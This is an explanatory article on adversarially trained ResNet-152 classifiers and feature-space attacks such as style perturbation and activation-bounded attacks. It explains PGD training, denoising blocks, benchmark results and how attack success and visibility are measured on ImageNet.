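# Adversarially trained ResNets and feature-space attacks: why robustness to pixel perturbations does not carry over

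## What are a robust ResNet and a feature-space attack?

An adversarially trained ResNet is an image classifier trained on deliberately altered pictures so that it would still give the right answer on pictures altered in the same way. The alterations are nearly always small changes to pixels, under a fixed limit. In a feature-space attack, the attacker tries to fool a classifier by changing, or setting the limit on, the quantities it computes internally between the pixels and its answer. The pixels may then change a great deal. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2021) traces adversarial attacks to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Most attacks since then have worked directly on pixels, and most defences guard against those attacks.

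### From pixels to labels

The image classifiers discussed here take as input 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. They output one score, called a logit, for each possible label. Logits can be positive or negative, and the label with the highest logit is the network's prediction. Sorting the logits ranks all the labels, so a researcher can check whether the true label came first or at least in the top five.

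A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three labels and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true label. It is 0.14 if the first label is true and 4.14 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower this loss.

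Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 classification set has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The set contains about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which are used for testing.

### What the 152 counts

ResNet is short for residual network. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) to overcome a problem with training deep networks. A network is a stack of layers, each of which combines its inputs using learned weights and passes the result on. Extra layers should do no harm, since they could copy their input forward. Yet a plain 34-layer network made more errors on the ImageNet validation images than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Its error on the training images was also higher, so overfitting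 could not explain the difference, and training was failing to find even the solution in which the extra layers copy their input.

The remedy was to build the copying in. A residual block takes an input x, computes some function F of it with two or three layers, and adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input through several nonlinear layers. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, now lower than the 18-layer version's 27.88%.

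ResNet-152 is named for its 152 layers with learned weights. The network has 50 blocks, in groups of 3, 8, 36 and 3. Each block has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input, so the blocks contain 150 layers in total. The other two layers are a convolution before the first block and a final layer that produces the 1,000 logits.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

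An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same thing in it. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) give a typical case in which an ordinary ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a digital clock "space heater" after each pixel value is changed by at most 16 out of 256 brightness levels. The same group then trained a ResNet-152 to resist changes of this size, and that network later became a target for feature-space attacks.

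Calling a network robust means little without a threat model, which defines what changes an attacker may make, what the attacker knows and what counts as success.

A pixel attack must usually keep the altered image within a set distance of the original. If δ is the list of changes, with one entry per colour value, the L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change, max |δᵢ|, and the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, √(Σ δᵢ²). Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 16 levels then becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, so no colour value may change by more than about 6% of its full range.

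The same change can be large in one distance and small in the other. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 distance of only √3, about 1.7. Shifting all 150,528 values by 16/255 gives an L-infinity distance of just 0.063 and an L2 distance of about 24.3.

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute exactly how the loss responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. Most of the attacks on robust ResNets described here are white-box, which is the harder test for a defence.

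A targeted attack succeeds only if the network chooses a specific wrong label picked by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the network chooses any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are much easier because there are 999 wrong labels, many of them similar to the right one.

### One step of a pixel attack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack under a pixel limit, and Xie and colleagues found it the strongest of several they tried. The attacker first runs the current image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows, for every colour value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every value by one small fixed step in the useful direction. Finally comes the projection: any value that has strayed past the limit goes back to the limit. For a targeted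 attack under an L-infinity limit, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(gₜ), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

Here x₀ is the original image, xₜ the image after t steps, α the step size, ε the perturbation limit, and gₜ the gradient of the loss for the target label. The minus sign makes each step lower this loss, which raises the probability the network assigns to the target label. In an untargeted attack, the loss refers to the true label and the sign becomes a plus. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step, however weak its influence on the loss. A second clip, omitted from the formula, keeps each pixel value within the valid range.

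Xie and colleagues trained their networks with a limit of 16 levels, a step size of 1 and 30 steps per image. A colour value that starts at 100 can therefore vary between 84 and 116. If it is already at 116 and a gradient step raises it to 117, the clip returns it to 116.

The basic iterative method, or BIM, repeats the same step but starts from the clean image, whereas PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) chose BIM as the pixel-attack baseline in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* because they found that the random start made the changes noticeably easier to see and the attack only slightly more successful.

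The attacker's goal can greatly affect how accurate a model remains under attack. In 2021 experiments by Xu and colleagues, one adversarially trained ImageNet model kept 42.60% accuracy under targeted PGD but only 12.50% under untargeted PGD, even though the untargeted attack changed pixels about half as much (an L-infinity distance of 0.03 against 0.06).

### Limits on pixels and limits on features

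Activations are the numbers that each inner layer of a network outputs for a given image. Researchers also call them features, on the working assumption that a strong activation marks something in the picture, such as an edge, a texture or a patch of fur. In a ResNet-152, they are grouped into channels, each a map of how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the image. The first group of blocks outputs 256 maps of 56 by 56 values, and the last group outputs 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. The network averages each of these last maps into a single number, and the final layer computes the logits from the 2,048 averages.

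Each channel has a mean, a spread around that mean, and a pattern of high and low values. Xu and colleagues treat the mean and spread as the image's style and the pattern as its content, an idea borrowed from style transfer (software that repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture). This is a convenient approximation, because changing a channel's mean could also change the content a person sees.

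A colour shift shows how the two sorts of limit differ. Adding 0.1 to every red value in a photograph of a llama and subtracting 0.1 from every blue one, leaving aside the few pixels already at the end of the scale, gives a picture of the same llama in slightly warmer light. The L-infinity distance is 0.1, well over the limit of 0.063, and the L2 distance is about 31.7, more than any change within that L-infinity limit could reach. But all the values in each channel have moved by the same amount, so the two pictures are identical once each channel's mean is subtracted. A limit on how far each channel's mean may move can therefore allow this picture, even though the pixel limit excludes it.

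Attacks can make large pixel changes and still produce natural-looking images. *ColorFool* (2020) changes colours within ranges that people perceive as natural, without a small limit on how much each pixel can change. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an altered photograph of a llama differs from the original by 183/255 at its most changed value and by 28.55 in L2 distance, but still looks like an ordinary photograph. In timed comparisons across several attack strengths, people mistook the altered picture for the real one 41.9% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%.

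Some of the pixel distance in that method comes from the decoder, a second network that the attacker uses to turn the altered activations back into pixels. The decoder is imperfect, so it changes the image even without an attack. In the untargeted ImageNet tests, attacked images were at an average L2 distance of 54.89 from the originals, while images that had only been passed through the decoder were at 44.67. A large pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to the attack's strength.

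Conversely, a faint speckle can stay within a tight pixel limit and still disturb the features badly. Xie and colleagues observed that such perturbations grow from layer to layer, until the network's feature maps show strong activations where the picture contains nothing relevant.

Feature-space attacks differ in what they limit. In the style attack of 2021, the attacker may raise or lower the mean and spread of each channel by a bounded factor, and the decoder then turns the altered features into an image. In the activation-bounded attack of 2022, called D2B, the attacker changes pixels freely but is penalized when individual activations move far from their original values. Xu and colleagues note that a pixel attack is formally a special case of a feature-space attack in which the features are the pixels themselves.

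In the 2021 tests, a style attack reduced an ImageNet model's accuracy from 61.25% to 1.25%, even though the model had been trained against pixel perturbations. The published code, *Feature Space Attack* (2020), loads a ResNeXt-101, which is closely related to the ResNet-152. Xu and colleagues reported in 2022 that one setting of the style attack pushed the true label out of the adversarially trained ResNet-152's top five predictions on 66% of images.

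## What does adversarial training do to a ResNet-152?

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from and can leave its architecture unchanged. Before each weight update, the training program attacks the current network by searching for a small change to each image that raises the network's loss. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Because each update changes the network, the program has to compute new attacks for every batch.

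### The min-max objective

Researchers usually write the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its true label, L for the cross-entropy loss and E for the average over the training images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change δ within the limit ε. The trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change, which is the outer minimum.

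With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true label's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. If p is 0.867 on the clean image, the derivative is −0.133 and the weights barely change. If a perturbation within the limit lowers p to 0.016, the derivative is −0.984, more than seven times as large. Adversarial training therefore keeps correcting the network on images from which it would learn little in ordinary training.

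Nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a network of this size, because the loss is a very irregular function of 150,528 pixel values. PGD approximates the solution, and the weights adapt to the perturbations it finds. The objective also has no term for changes outside the limit, so a network could minimise it perfectly and still fail on an image in which one colour value has changed by slightly more than ε.

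### The recipe of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues took the basic method from earlier work and attributed part of their success to implementing it well at the scale of ImageNet. One update of their ResNet-152 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 training images, 32 on each of 128 GPUs.
2. For each image, pick a wrong label at random as the target.
3. Choose where the attack starts: at the clean image for 20% of batches, and at a random point within 16 levels of it for the other 80%.
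4. Run 30 PGD steps of one level each towards the target label, within the limit of 16 levels.
5. Compute the loss of the altered images against their true labels, and take one gradient step on the weights. The batch contains no clean images.

Thirty steps of one level each can move a colour value from its clean-image value to the limit, and almost across the whole permitted range, which is 32 levels wide.

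The 30 attack steps make training take about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training ran for 110 passes through the data, or roughly 34,000 updates, and took about 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. That is about 6,700 GPU-hours, or nine months on a single GPU. The shallower ResNet-101 took 38 hours.

*Feature Space Attack*, the released code for the 2021 style attack, includes a copy of Facebook's training program. The learning rate rises to 1.6 over the first five passes, then falls tenfold after each of passes 35, 70 and 95. The data loader also crops, flips and recolours the training photographs at random before the attack begins. For example, it multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, which can raise a colour value from 150 to 210, a shift of 60 levels. Training therefore includes colour changes far beyond the 16-level limit, but they are random and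 not optimised to raise the network's loss.

The recipe also departs from the min-max objective because its PGD attack lowers the loss on a random wrong label instead of raising the loss on the true label as much as possible. The two are related because the probabilities add up to one. If the target label reaches a probability of 0.9, the true label has at most 0.1 left, so its loss is at least 2.3. But a random target is seldom the easiest wrong label to reach. If ten of the 999 wrong labels closely resemble the true one, the attack targets one of those ten only about 1% of the time.

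### Feature noise

Xie and colleagues wanted to promote a modified ResNet-152. They reasoned that the pixel limit applies only at the input, so a perturbation can grow from layer to layer. They called the resulting spurious activations "feature noise". In their account, these activations eventually overwhelm those that belong to the real object, and the prediction changes.

The evidence for this account is mostly visual. Xie and colleagues compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean and attacked versions of the same photographs, and the maps for the attacked versions look speckled. They tried to measure this noise, but it was hard to compare between networks because changing the architecture or training method also changes the size and distribution of all the features.

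### The denoising block

Their remedy was to insert blocks that smooth the feature maps. The standard version adds four of them to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each group of residual blocks. The smoothing inside a block uses non-local means, a method from image processing that replaces the value at each location with a weighted average over all locations:

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the list of channel values at location i, f(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a weight that depends on how well the features at locations i and j match, and C is a normalising factor. Suppose one channel has activations of 9, 1 and 2 at three locations, and their weights for the first location are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The new value at the first location is 3.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 4.5, so the isolated spike there shrinks to half its original value.

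Xie and colleagues tried two weighting functions. The Gaussian version transforms the features with two learned projections, then applies a softmax to the dot products of the transformed features to get weights that add up to one. This is the same computation as self-attention, the core operation of transformers. The simpler dot-product version sets f to xᵢ · xⱼ and C to the number of locations, and needs no learned parameters.

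Smoothing can erase real detail along with noise, so the block keeps its original input through a skip connection, as in an ordinary residual block. The smoothed map goes through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each location without using neighbouring locations, and is then added to that input. Training can thus adjust how much smoothing to apply. In the released code, the smoothed branch starts with a scale of zero, so a denoising block initially outputs its input unchanged.

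Earlier defences often cleaned the pixels with operations that have no useful gradient, and white-box attackers got round them by approximating the gradient. The denoising blocks are differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients directly through them and use those gradients to tailor the perturbation to the blocks. This makes the white-box results below a fairer test.

### Which parts of the block matter

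Xie and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time. The full Gaussian version kept 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and 45.5% under 100 steps. Without the 1×1 convolution, these figures fell to 52.1% and 36.8%. A ResNet-152 with no denoising scored slightly higher under the 10-step attack, at 52.5%, so smoothing alone gained nothing in that test. Without the skip connection, the loss never came down and training failed.

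To check whether extra parameters explained the improvement, Xie and colleagues built a "null" block that keeps the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but does no smoothing. They also tried adding four ordinary residual blocks. Both did worse in the white-box tests than every kind of denoising, including a simple mean over each 3×3 neighbourhood. The mean filter has exactly as many parameters as the null block, so parameter count cannot explain the difference between them. Against black-box attacks, however, the local filters (mean, median and bilateral) scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, close to the null block's 44.1%. Only the non-local versions did clearly better, at 46.2% and 46.4%.

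### What the training gained and what it cost

The main results are accuracies on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. All the attacks in the table use a limit of 16 levels.

| Test | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, after ordinary training | 78.91% | 79.08% |
| Clean images, after adversarial training | 62.32% | 65.30% |
| Targeted PGD, 10 steps, after adversarial training | 52.5% | 55.7% |
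| Targeted PGD, 2,000 steps, after adversarial training | 39.2% | 42.6% |

Adversarial training lowered the plain network's clean accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, or about 8,300 of the 50,000 images. The denoised network lost 13.8 points. Xie and colleagues noted that other researchers had seen the same trade-off and left its explanation to future work.

In return, the plain network still classified 39.2% of images correctly after 2,000 attack steps, far more steps than earlier ImageNet studies had tried. Accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that running this form of PGD for longer would have little further effect. But accuracy was 52.5% after 10 steps, so a short test would have overstated the network's robustness. The 13.3-point difference is about four times the gain from adding denoising blocks.

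Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. The previous best result under the 10-step attack was 27.9%, from adversarial logit pairing on a different architecture, Inception-v3. A plain ResNet-101 trained with the new recipe reached 49.7%, the deeper ResNet-152 added 2.8 points, and denoising added another 3.2. Xie and colleagues cautioned that differences in architecture and implementation affect the comparison between the Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 results.

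The denoised network's lead under attack (3.2 to 3.4 points) is also barely larger than its 3.0-point lead on clean images. The denoising blocks may therefore have improved the adversarially trained network in general, with little of the gain specific to attacks. But with ordinary training, every variant stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline.

A more serious limitation is that the attacks used for training and for white-box testing were both targeted, with the target label chosen at random. Xie and colleagues counted any wrong answer as an error, even if it wasn't the target, but the attack never searched for the easiest wrong answer. The accuracies of 39.2% and 42.6% therefore measure resistance to the kind of perturbation used in training. Untargeted attacks reduce the accuracy of such networks much further.

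### The black-box competition

Xie and colleagues also entered the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, where other teams attacked their network using methods they did not know. The organisers used a secret set of ImageNet-like images and allowed changes of up to 32 levels, twice the limit in training. They counted an image as correct only if the network correctly classified every attacker's version of it.

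This rule is harsh with 48 attackers. If each attack fooled a network on 1% of images, and the failures were independent, the network would withstand all 48 attacks on only about 62% of images (0.99⁴⁸). Xie and colleagues applied the rule to the winner of the 2017 competition, using the five best attacks from that year. It scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two attacks that hurt it most. Their own plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1% against all five, and a version with a denoising block after every residual block scored 49.5%.

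Their entry won the 2018 competition with 50.6%. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. The winning entry used a ResNeXt-101, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups, and added denoising after every residual block. In white-box tests at 16 levels, it was no more robust than the ResNet-152 models, keeping 56.0% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 40.4% after 100.

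These black-box scores at a limit of 32 levels are higher than the plain ResNet-152's 39.2% under the long white-box attack at a limit of 16. The black-box attackers could not compute the defending network's gradients, which hindered them more than the larger limit helped them. The competition tested the defence against unfamiliar methods, but all of them limited how much each pixel could change.

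### Which network is ResNet152-Adv?

In their 2022 paper on the activation-bounded attack, Xu and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues and called it ResNet152-Adv. They did not say whether it was the plain network or the one with denoising blocks, and it could plausibly be either.

Facebook published its robust networks and their training program, as announced in Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*. The program defines three architectures: a plain ResNet, a ResNet with four denoising blocks, and the ResNeXt-101 with denoising throughout. HyperAI's benchmark table, *Adversarial Defense On Imagenet Targeted Pgd*, lists a plain ResNet-152 at 39.0%, a denoised one at 42.8% and the ResNeXt-101 at 40.4%.

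The file names are weak evidence for the plain network. A user's question listed in Ecosyste.ms' *facebookresearch/ImageNet-Adversarial-Training issues and pull requests* is about a file called R152.npz, while the ResNeXt-101 file is called X101-DenoiseAll.npz. If Facebook named its files consistently, R152 would be the network without denoising, and its name is closer to "ResNet152". However, the code for the 2021 style attack loads the denoised ResNeXt-101, so the same research group had already worked with a denoised model.

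A diagram in the 2022 paper shows the last residual block of the network's first group, with no denoising in it. This does not settle whether ResNet152-Adv has denoising blocks either, because in the denoised network the extra block comes after that residual block, outside the diagram. Under pixel attacks, including the denoising blocks shifts accuracy by about three points. Their effect under feature-space attacks is harder to guess, since they act directly on the activations that such attacks disturb.

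### Robust ImageNet models since then

The figures from Xie and colleagues are now dated. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give more recent results for four classifiers they chose for their high accuracy under attack. Two are convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two are transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). The attacks are 100-step PGD and AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks), both with an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

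| Model | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

These percentages come from a random sample of 1,000 validation images, so they have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Reznik and colleagues consulted the public leaderboard RobustBench in February 2025, and newer models may do better than those in the table.

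Swin-L's clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 78.91% that a ResNet-152 reached without adversarial training. Adversarial training may still have lowered Swin-L's clean accuracy, which could be checked by comparing it with a Swin-L given ordinary training. The training of these models also differed from the older recipe in using a limit of 4/255 and only three PGD steps per update. All but the ResNet-101 trained for 300 passes through the data with stronger random alterations of the images.

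The gap between Swin-L's 62.3% and the denoised ResNet-152's 42.6% can't be read as a 20-point gain in robustness, because the tests differ in two ways that have opposite effects on the scores. One is that the newer test's limit is a quarter of the old one, which helps the defender. The largest possible L2 distance shrinks in proportion, from about 24.3 to 6.1.

The attacker's goal, however, is usually easier in the newer tests, since they are untargeted. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a husky succeeds if the network classifies it as "malamute", a very similar breed. A targeted attack with a random label may have to make the network classify the same photograph as "teapot", and could fail at 16/255 where an untargeted attack succeeds at 4/255. No formula converts one kind of score into the other, because the relationship between them depends on the network and on how similar the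 labels are.

Comparing the two ResNet-101 results directly would be misleading because the attacks differed. The older network kept 49.7% accuracy under a 10-step targeted attack at 16/255, and the newer one kept 46.5% under 100-step PGD at 4/255. Finding out which is harder to fool would require running the same attack on both, with the same limit and goal.

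## How is attack success measured, and why use top-5 error?

Running the same attack on two networks is only useful if the results are scored the same way. Robust accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly under an attack. Attack success rate is the share on which the attack meets its stated goal. Whether the two add up to 100% depends on which images the researcher counts.

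Take N test images, and write xᵢ for image i, xᵢ′ for its attacked version, yᵢ for its true label and f for the network's top prediction. The symbol # stands for "the number of". For an untargeted attack,

robust accuracy = #{i : f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ} / N

success rate over all images = #{i : f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / N

success rate over initially correct images = #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

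The success rate over all images is one minus robust accuracy. The rate over images the network initially classified correctly is usually lower, because it excludes images the network already misclassified. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the second rate equals 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy).

### Which images count

If attack success is measured over all images, an attack gets credit for images that the network already misclassifies. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) makes this point about a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 76% of 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. An attack that changed nothing would have a 24% success rate on the full set, so the study tested only images that the network first classified correctly.

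Whether success is counted over all images or only those classified correctly before the attack matters more for adversarially trained networks, which make more mistakes on clean images. In a 2021 comparison, Xu and colleagues reported a 58% success rate for PGD against a model with denoising blocks. The model's accuracy under targeted PGD was 42.60%, which leaves 57.4% of images misclassified, so the 58% was apparently counted over all images. But the model misclassified 38.75% of images with no attack. Among images it initially classified correctly, PGD's success rate would be only about 31%, and the style attack's would be about 80% rather than 88%. The gap between the two attacks would widen from 30 points to 49, so counting every image understates how much better the model resisted the pixel attack.

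### What the attacker must achieve

A targeted attack can miss its target label and still make the network misclassify the image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a team whose untargeted attack, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, fooled a ResNet-50 on 92.78% of images and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 83.73%. The team built a targeted version in a similar way and counted a success only when the classifier chose the target label. This version transferred poorly to other networks, but they typically still gave a wrong label, so many of its failures would have counted as successes for an untargeted attack.

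Xie and colleagues aimed their attacks at random labels but counted any wrong answer as an error, so their robust accuracy falls between the scores that a strictly targeted test and an untargeted test would give.

The targeted and untargeted results in the 2021 tests may also differ partly because they describe different networks. The 42.60% that Xu and colleagues gave for targeted PGD matches the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues had published for the denoised ResNet-152 after 2,000 steps. This could be a coincidence, but if the figure came from the earlier paper, the untargeted 12.50% may be for a different network.

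When a dataset has few labels, a researcher can try every target. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) counts, for each image, how many of the other labels the attack can make the network predict. If the count is zero, the untargeted attack has failed too. This takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures with ten classes, but would take 999 on ImageNet, which is one reason for choosing targets at random.

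A related measure, the fooling rate, is the share of images on which the attack changes the network's prediction. It does not depend on the true label, so it also counts images on which the attack corrects a wrong prediction.

### Attack steps, limits and sample size

A success rate also depends on how many steps the attack runs. Against Xie and colleagues' denoised ResNet-152, PGD's success rate over all images rises by less than a third, from 44.3% after 10 steps to 57.4% after 2,000. Over initially correct images, it more than doubles, from 14.7% to 34.8%, assuming the attack never corrected a misclassified image. Most of the 10-step attack's apparent successes were images the network misclassified even without an attack.

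Running each attack until it stops improving avoids the need to choose a number of steps. Xu and colleagues did this in their 2022 tests for BIM, the style attack, their own activation-bounded attack and three others. They fixed the number of steps in advance for two attacks with no limit on the size of the change, because more steps would only have altered the picture further.

The perturbation limit matters as much as the number of steps. On the adversarially trained ResNet-152, BIM succeeded on 37% of images with a limit of 2% of the pixel range (about 5 levels out of 255) and on 58% with a limit of 4% (about 10 levels). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) plots success rate against the limit by searching for the smallest limit at which an attack fools the network on each image. The success rate at any limit is then the share of images whose smallest limit is no larger.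 The ranking of two defences can change with the limit, which a comparison at one limit would not show.

Sampling error is easy to overlook. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of n independently drawn images, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A rate of 0.58 on 100 images has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.68. On the 50,000 images that Xie and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.002.

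The 2022 human study used 100 image pairs for each attack setting, and the success rates probably come from samples of about that size. On ResNet-152, the success rate was 0.58 for BIM at the 4% limit and 0.61 for the mildest setting of the activation-bounded attack. With 100 independent images for each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, more than twice the difference itself. Using the same images for both attacks would probably reduce this error, because an image that is easy for one attack is often easy for the other. The differences between BIM and the stronger settings of the activation-bounded attack are much larger and well outside the margin of error.

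The 2021 human study probably used an even smaller sample. All the model accuracies in its chart of attack strengths are multiples of 1/64, as they would be with 64 test images. With that many images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

### The logit gap, for when every attack succeeds

Against a network without adversarial training, success rates are almost useless for comparing attacks because nearly all of them are close to 100%. Xu and colleagues therefore used two different tests in 2022. On the adversarially trained ResNet-152 they ran untargeted attacks and reported success rates. On an ordinary ResNet-50 they ran targeted attacks and reported a confidence score, which for an image x′ and a target label t is

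confidence = zₜ(x′) − max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′)

The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit among all the other labels. A positive score means that the network chose the target. *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, explains that a larger positive score means that the network is more confident in its mistake.

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the gap between the first two labels is 2, which makes the first e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. On the ordinary ResNet-50, BIM at the 4% limit reached an average gap of 81.91. A gap of that size makes the target about 10³⁵ times as probable as the next most probable label. Any measure based on probabilities would round both this gap and a gap of 30 to 100%. The one-pixel study used such a measure, the average probability of the wrong label over successful attacks. It worked there because attacks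 that change so little seldom push the probability close to one.

A large gap can be useful to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017) proposed testing defences with high-confidence adversarial examples. Such examples often fooled a defended network even when they were made on an undefended one. An image that only just crosses the boundary between two labels on one network could easily be classified correctly by another.

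But the gap has no fixed scale. Doubling every logit doubles the gap without changing any prediction, and training also affects the scale. Xie and colleagues used label smoothing of 0.1, which in its usual form trains the network to give the true label a probability of about 0.9 and spread the remainder evenly over the other labels. With 1,000 labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and training penalizes larger gaps. A gap of 80 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a gap of 9 on such a network could therefore reflect similar certainty. This problem doesn't affect Xu and colleagues' comparison, because they compared gaps between attacks on one network.

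### Why success must be read together with visibility

An attacker could always succeed by replacing a photograph of a llama with one of a teapot, but this would show nothing about the network. Pixel attacks rule this out by limiting how much the pixels can change. Feature-space attacks have no common limit, and their various bounds can't be converted into a number of brightness levels. Xu and colleagues therefore plotted success against visibility and looked for attacks that succeeded often and were hard to see.

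The main measure of visibility was the human preference rate, the share of trials in which people take the attacked image for the real one. A rate of 50% means they cannot tell the two apart. In the 2022 study, participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a real image and its attacked version for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. Each participant first practised on five pairs, and three people judged each test pair. Across 37 attack settings, the study used 3,700 attacked images and 252 participants. With 300 judgements per setting, a preference rate has a standard error of about three points. The true error is somewhat larger because judgements of the same picture are not independent.

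One setting of the semantic attack, which changes colour and texture, succeeded on every image but had a preference rate of only 4%. BIM at the 2% limit had a preference rate of about 36%, close to what guessing would produce, but succeeded on only 37% of images. Success rates alone would greatly overstate the danger of the semantic attack where a person will inspect the images.

Preference rates from different studies are hard to compare. In 2021 Xu and colleagues showed each pair of images for three seconds and had ten people judge it. They also ran head-to-head trials between two attacks, in which people preferred PGD's images 60% of the time and the style attack's 40%. Because these trials compared the two attacks with each other, the 40% doesn't measure how often people would have mistaken the style attack's images for real ones.

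The question put to participants also limits what the rate can show. They were asked which picture looked unreal, not whether the altered picture still showed a llama. A garish but unmistakable llama would score badly even though its label is still correct, and a natural-looking picture of some other animal could score well. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a change was unfair to the classifier. Participants also saw the original beside the altered picture, and someone who saw only the altered one would probably notice less.

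The second measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, needs no participants. A program compares small windows of the two images, a and b, and averages the results. In its standard form, the score for a window is

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

where μₐ and μ_b are the mean brightnesses, σₐ² and σ_b² the variances, and σₐ_b the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. On a scale from 0 to 1 they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical images score 1, unrelated ones score near 0, and the lowest possible score is −1.

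Uniform brightening can lower SSIM much less than random noise does, even when the brightening changes each pixel more. If every pixel in a window with mean 0.5 becomes brighter by 0.1, the variances and covariance stay the same and the score is still 0.98. Adding random speckle of plus or minus 16/255 (about 0.06) to a nearly flat patch of sky with a standard deviation of 0.02 hardly changes the mean, but it lowers the score to about 0.30.

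This roughly matches how people see the two changes, but the match is far from exact. Xu and colleagues noted that similarity scores can be unreliable as limits on a perturbation. The hot-cold attack in their comparison uses SSIM as a constraint, so a good SSIM score for that attack is partly a result of its design. Where SSIM and the human study disagree, the human study is the better guide to whether a person would notice the change.

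### The top-5 rule

For the adversarially trained ResNet-152, Xu and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful only if the true label left the network's five highest-scoring labels:

top-5 success rate = #{i : rank of yᵢ on xᵢ′ > 5} / N

If the network ranks "malamute" first and the true label "husky" second, the prediction counts as an error under top-1 but not under top-5. Even so, with 1,000 labels, a network guessing at random would have the true label in its top five only 0.5% of the time.

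There are two good reasons to use top-5 error on ImageNet. The dataset has more than a hundred dog breeds, some of which many people could not tell apart. Many of its photographs also show several objects but have only one official label, so top-1 error counts a network as wrong if it names a different object in the picture. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives both reasons for using this measure, which it calls the "top-5-miss criterion". *FDA*, by Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu, likewise warns that a changed label can exaggerate the damage, for instance when a hound is relabelled as a terrier. To change the top-1 label, an attack may only need to reverse the order of two labels that were nearly tied.

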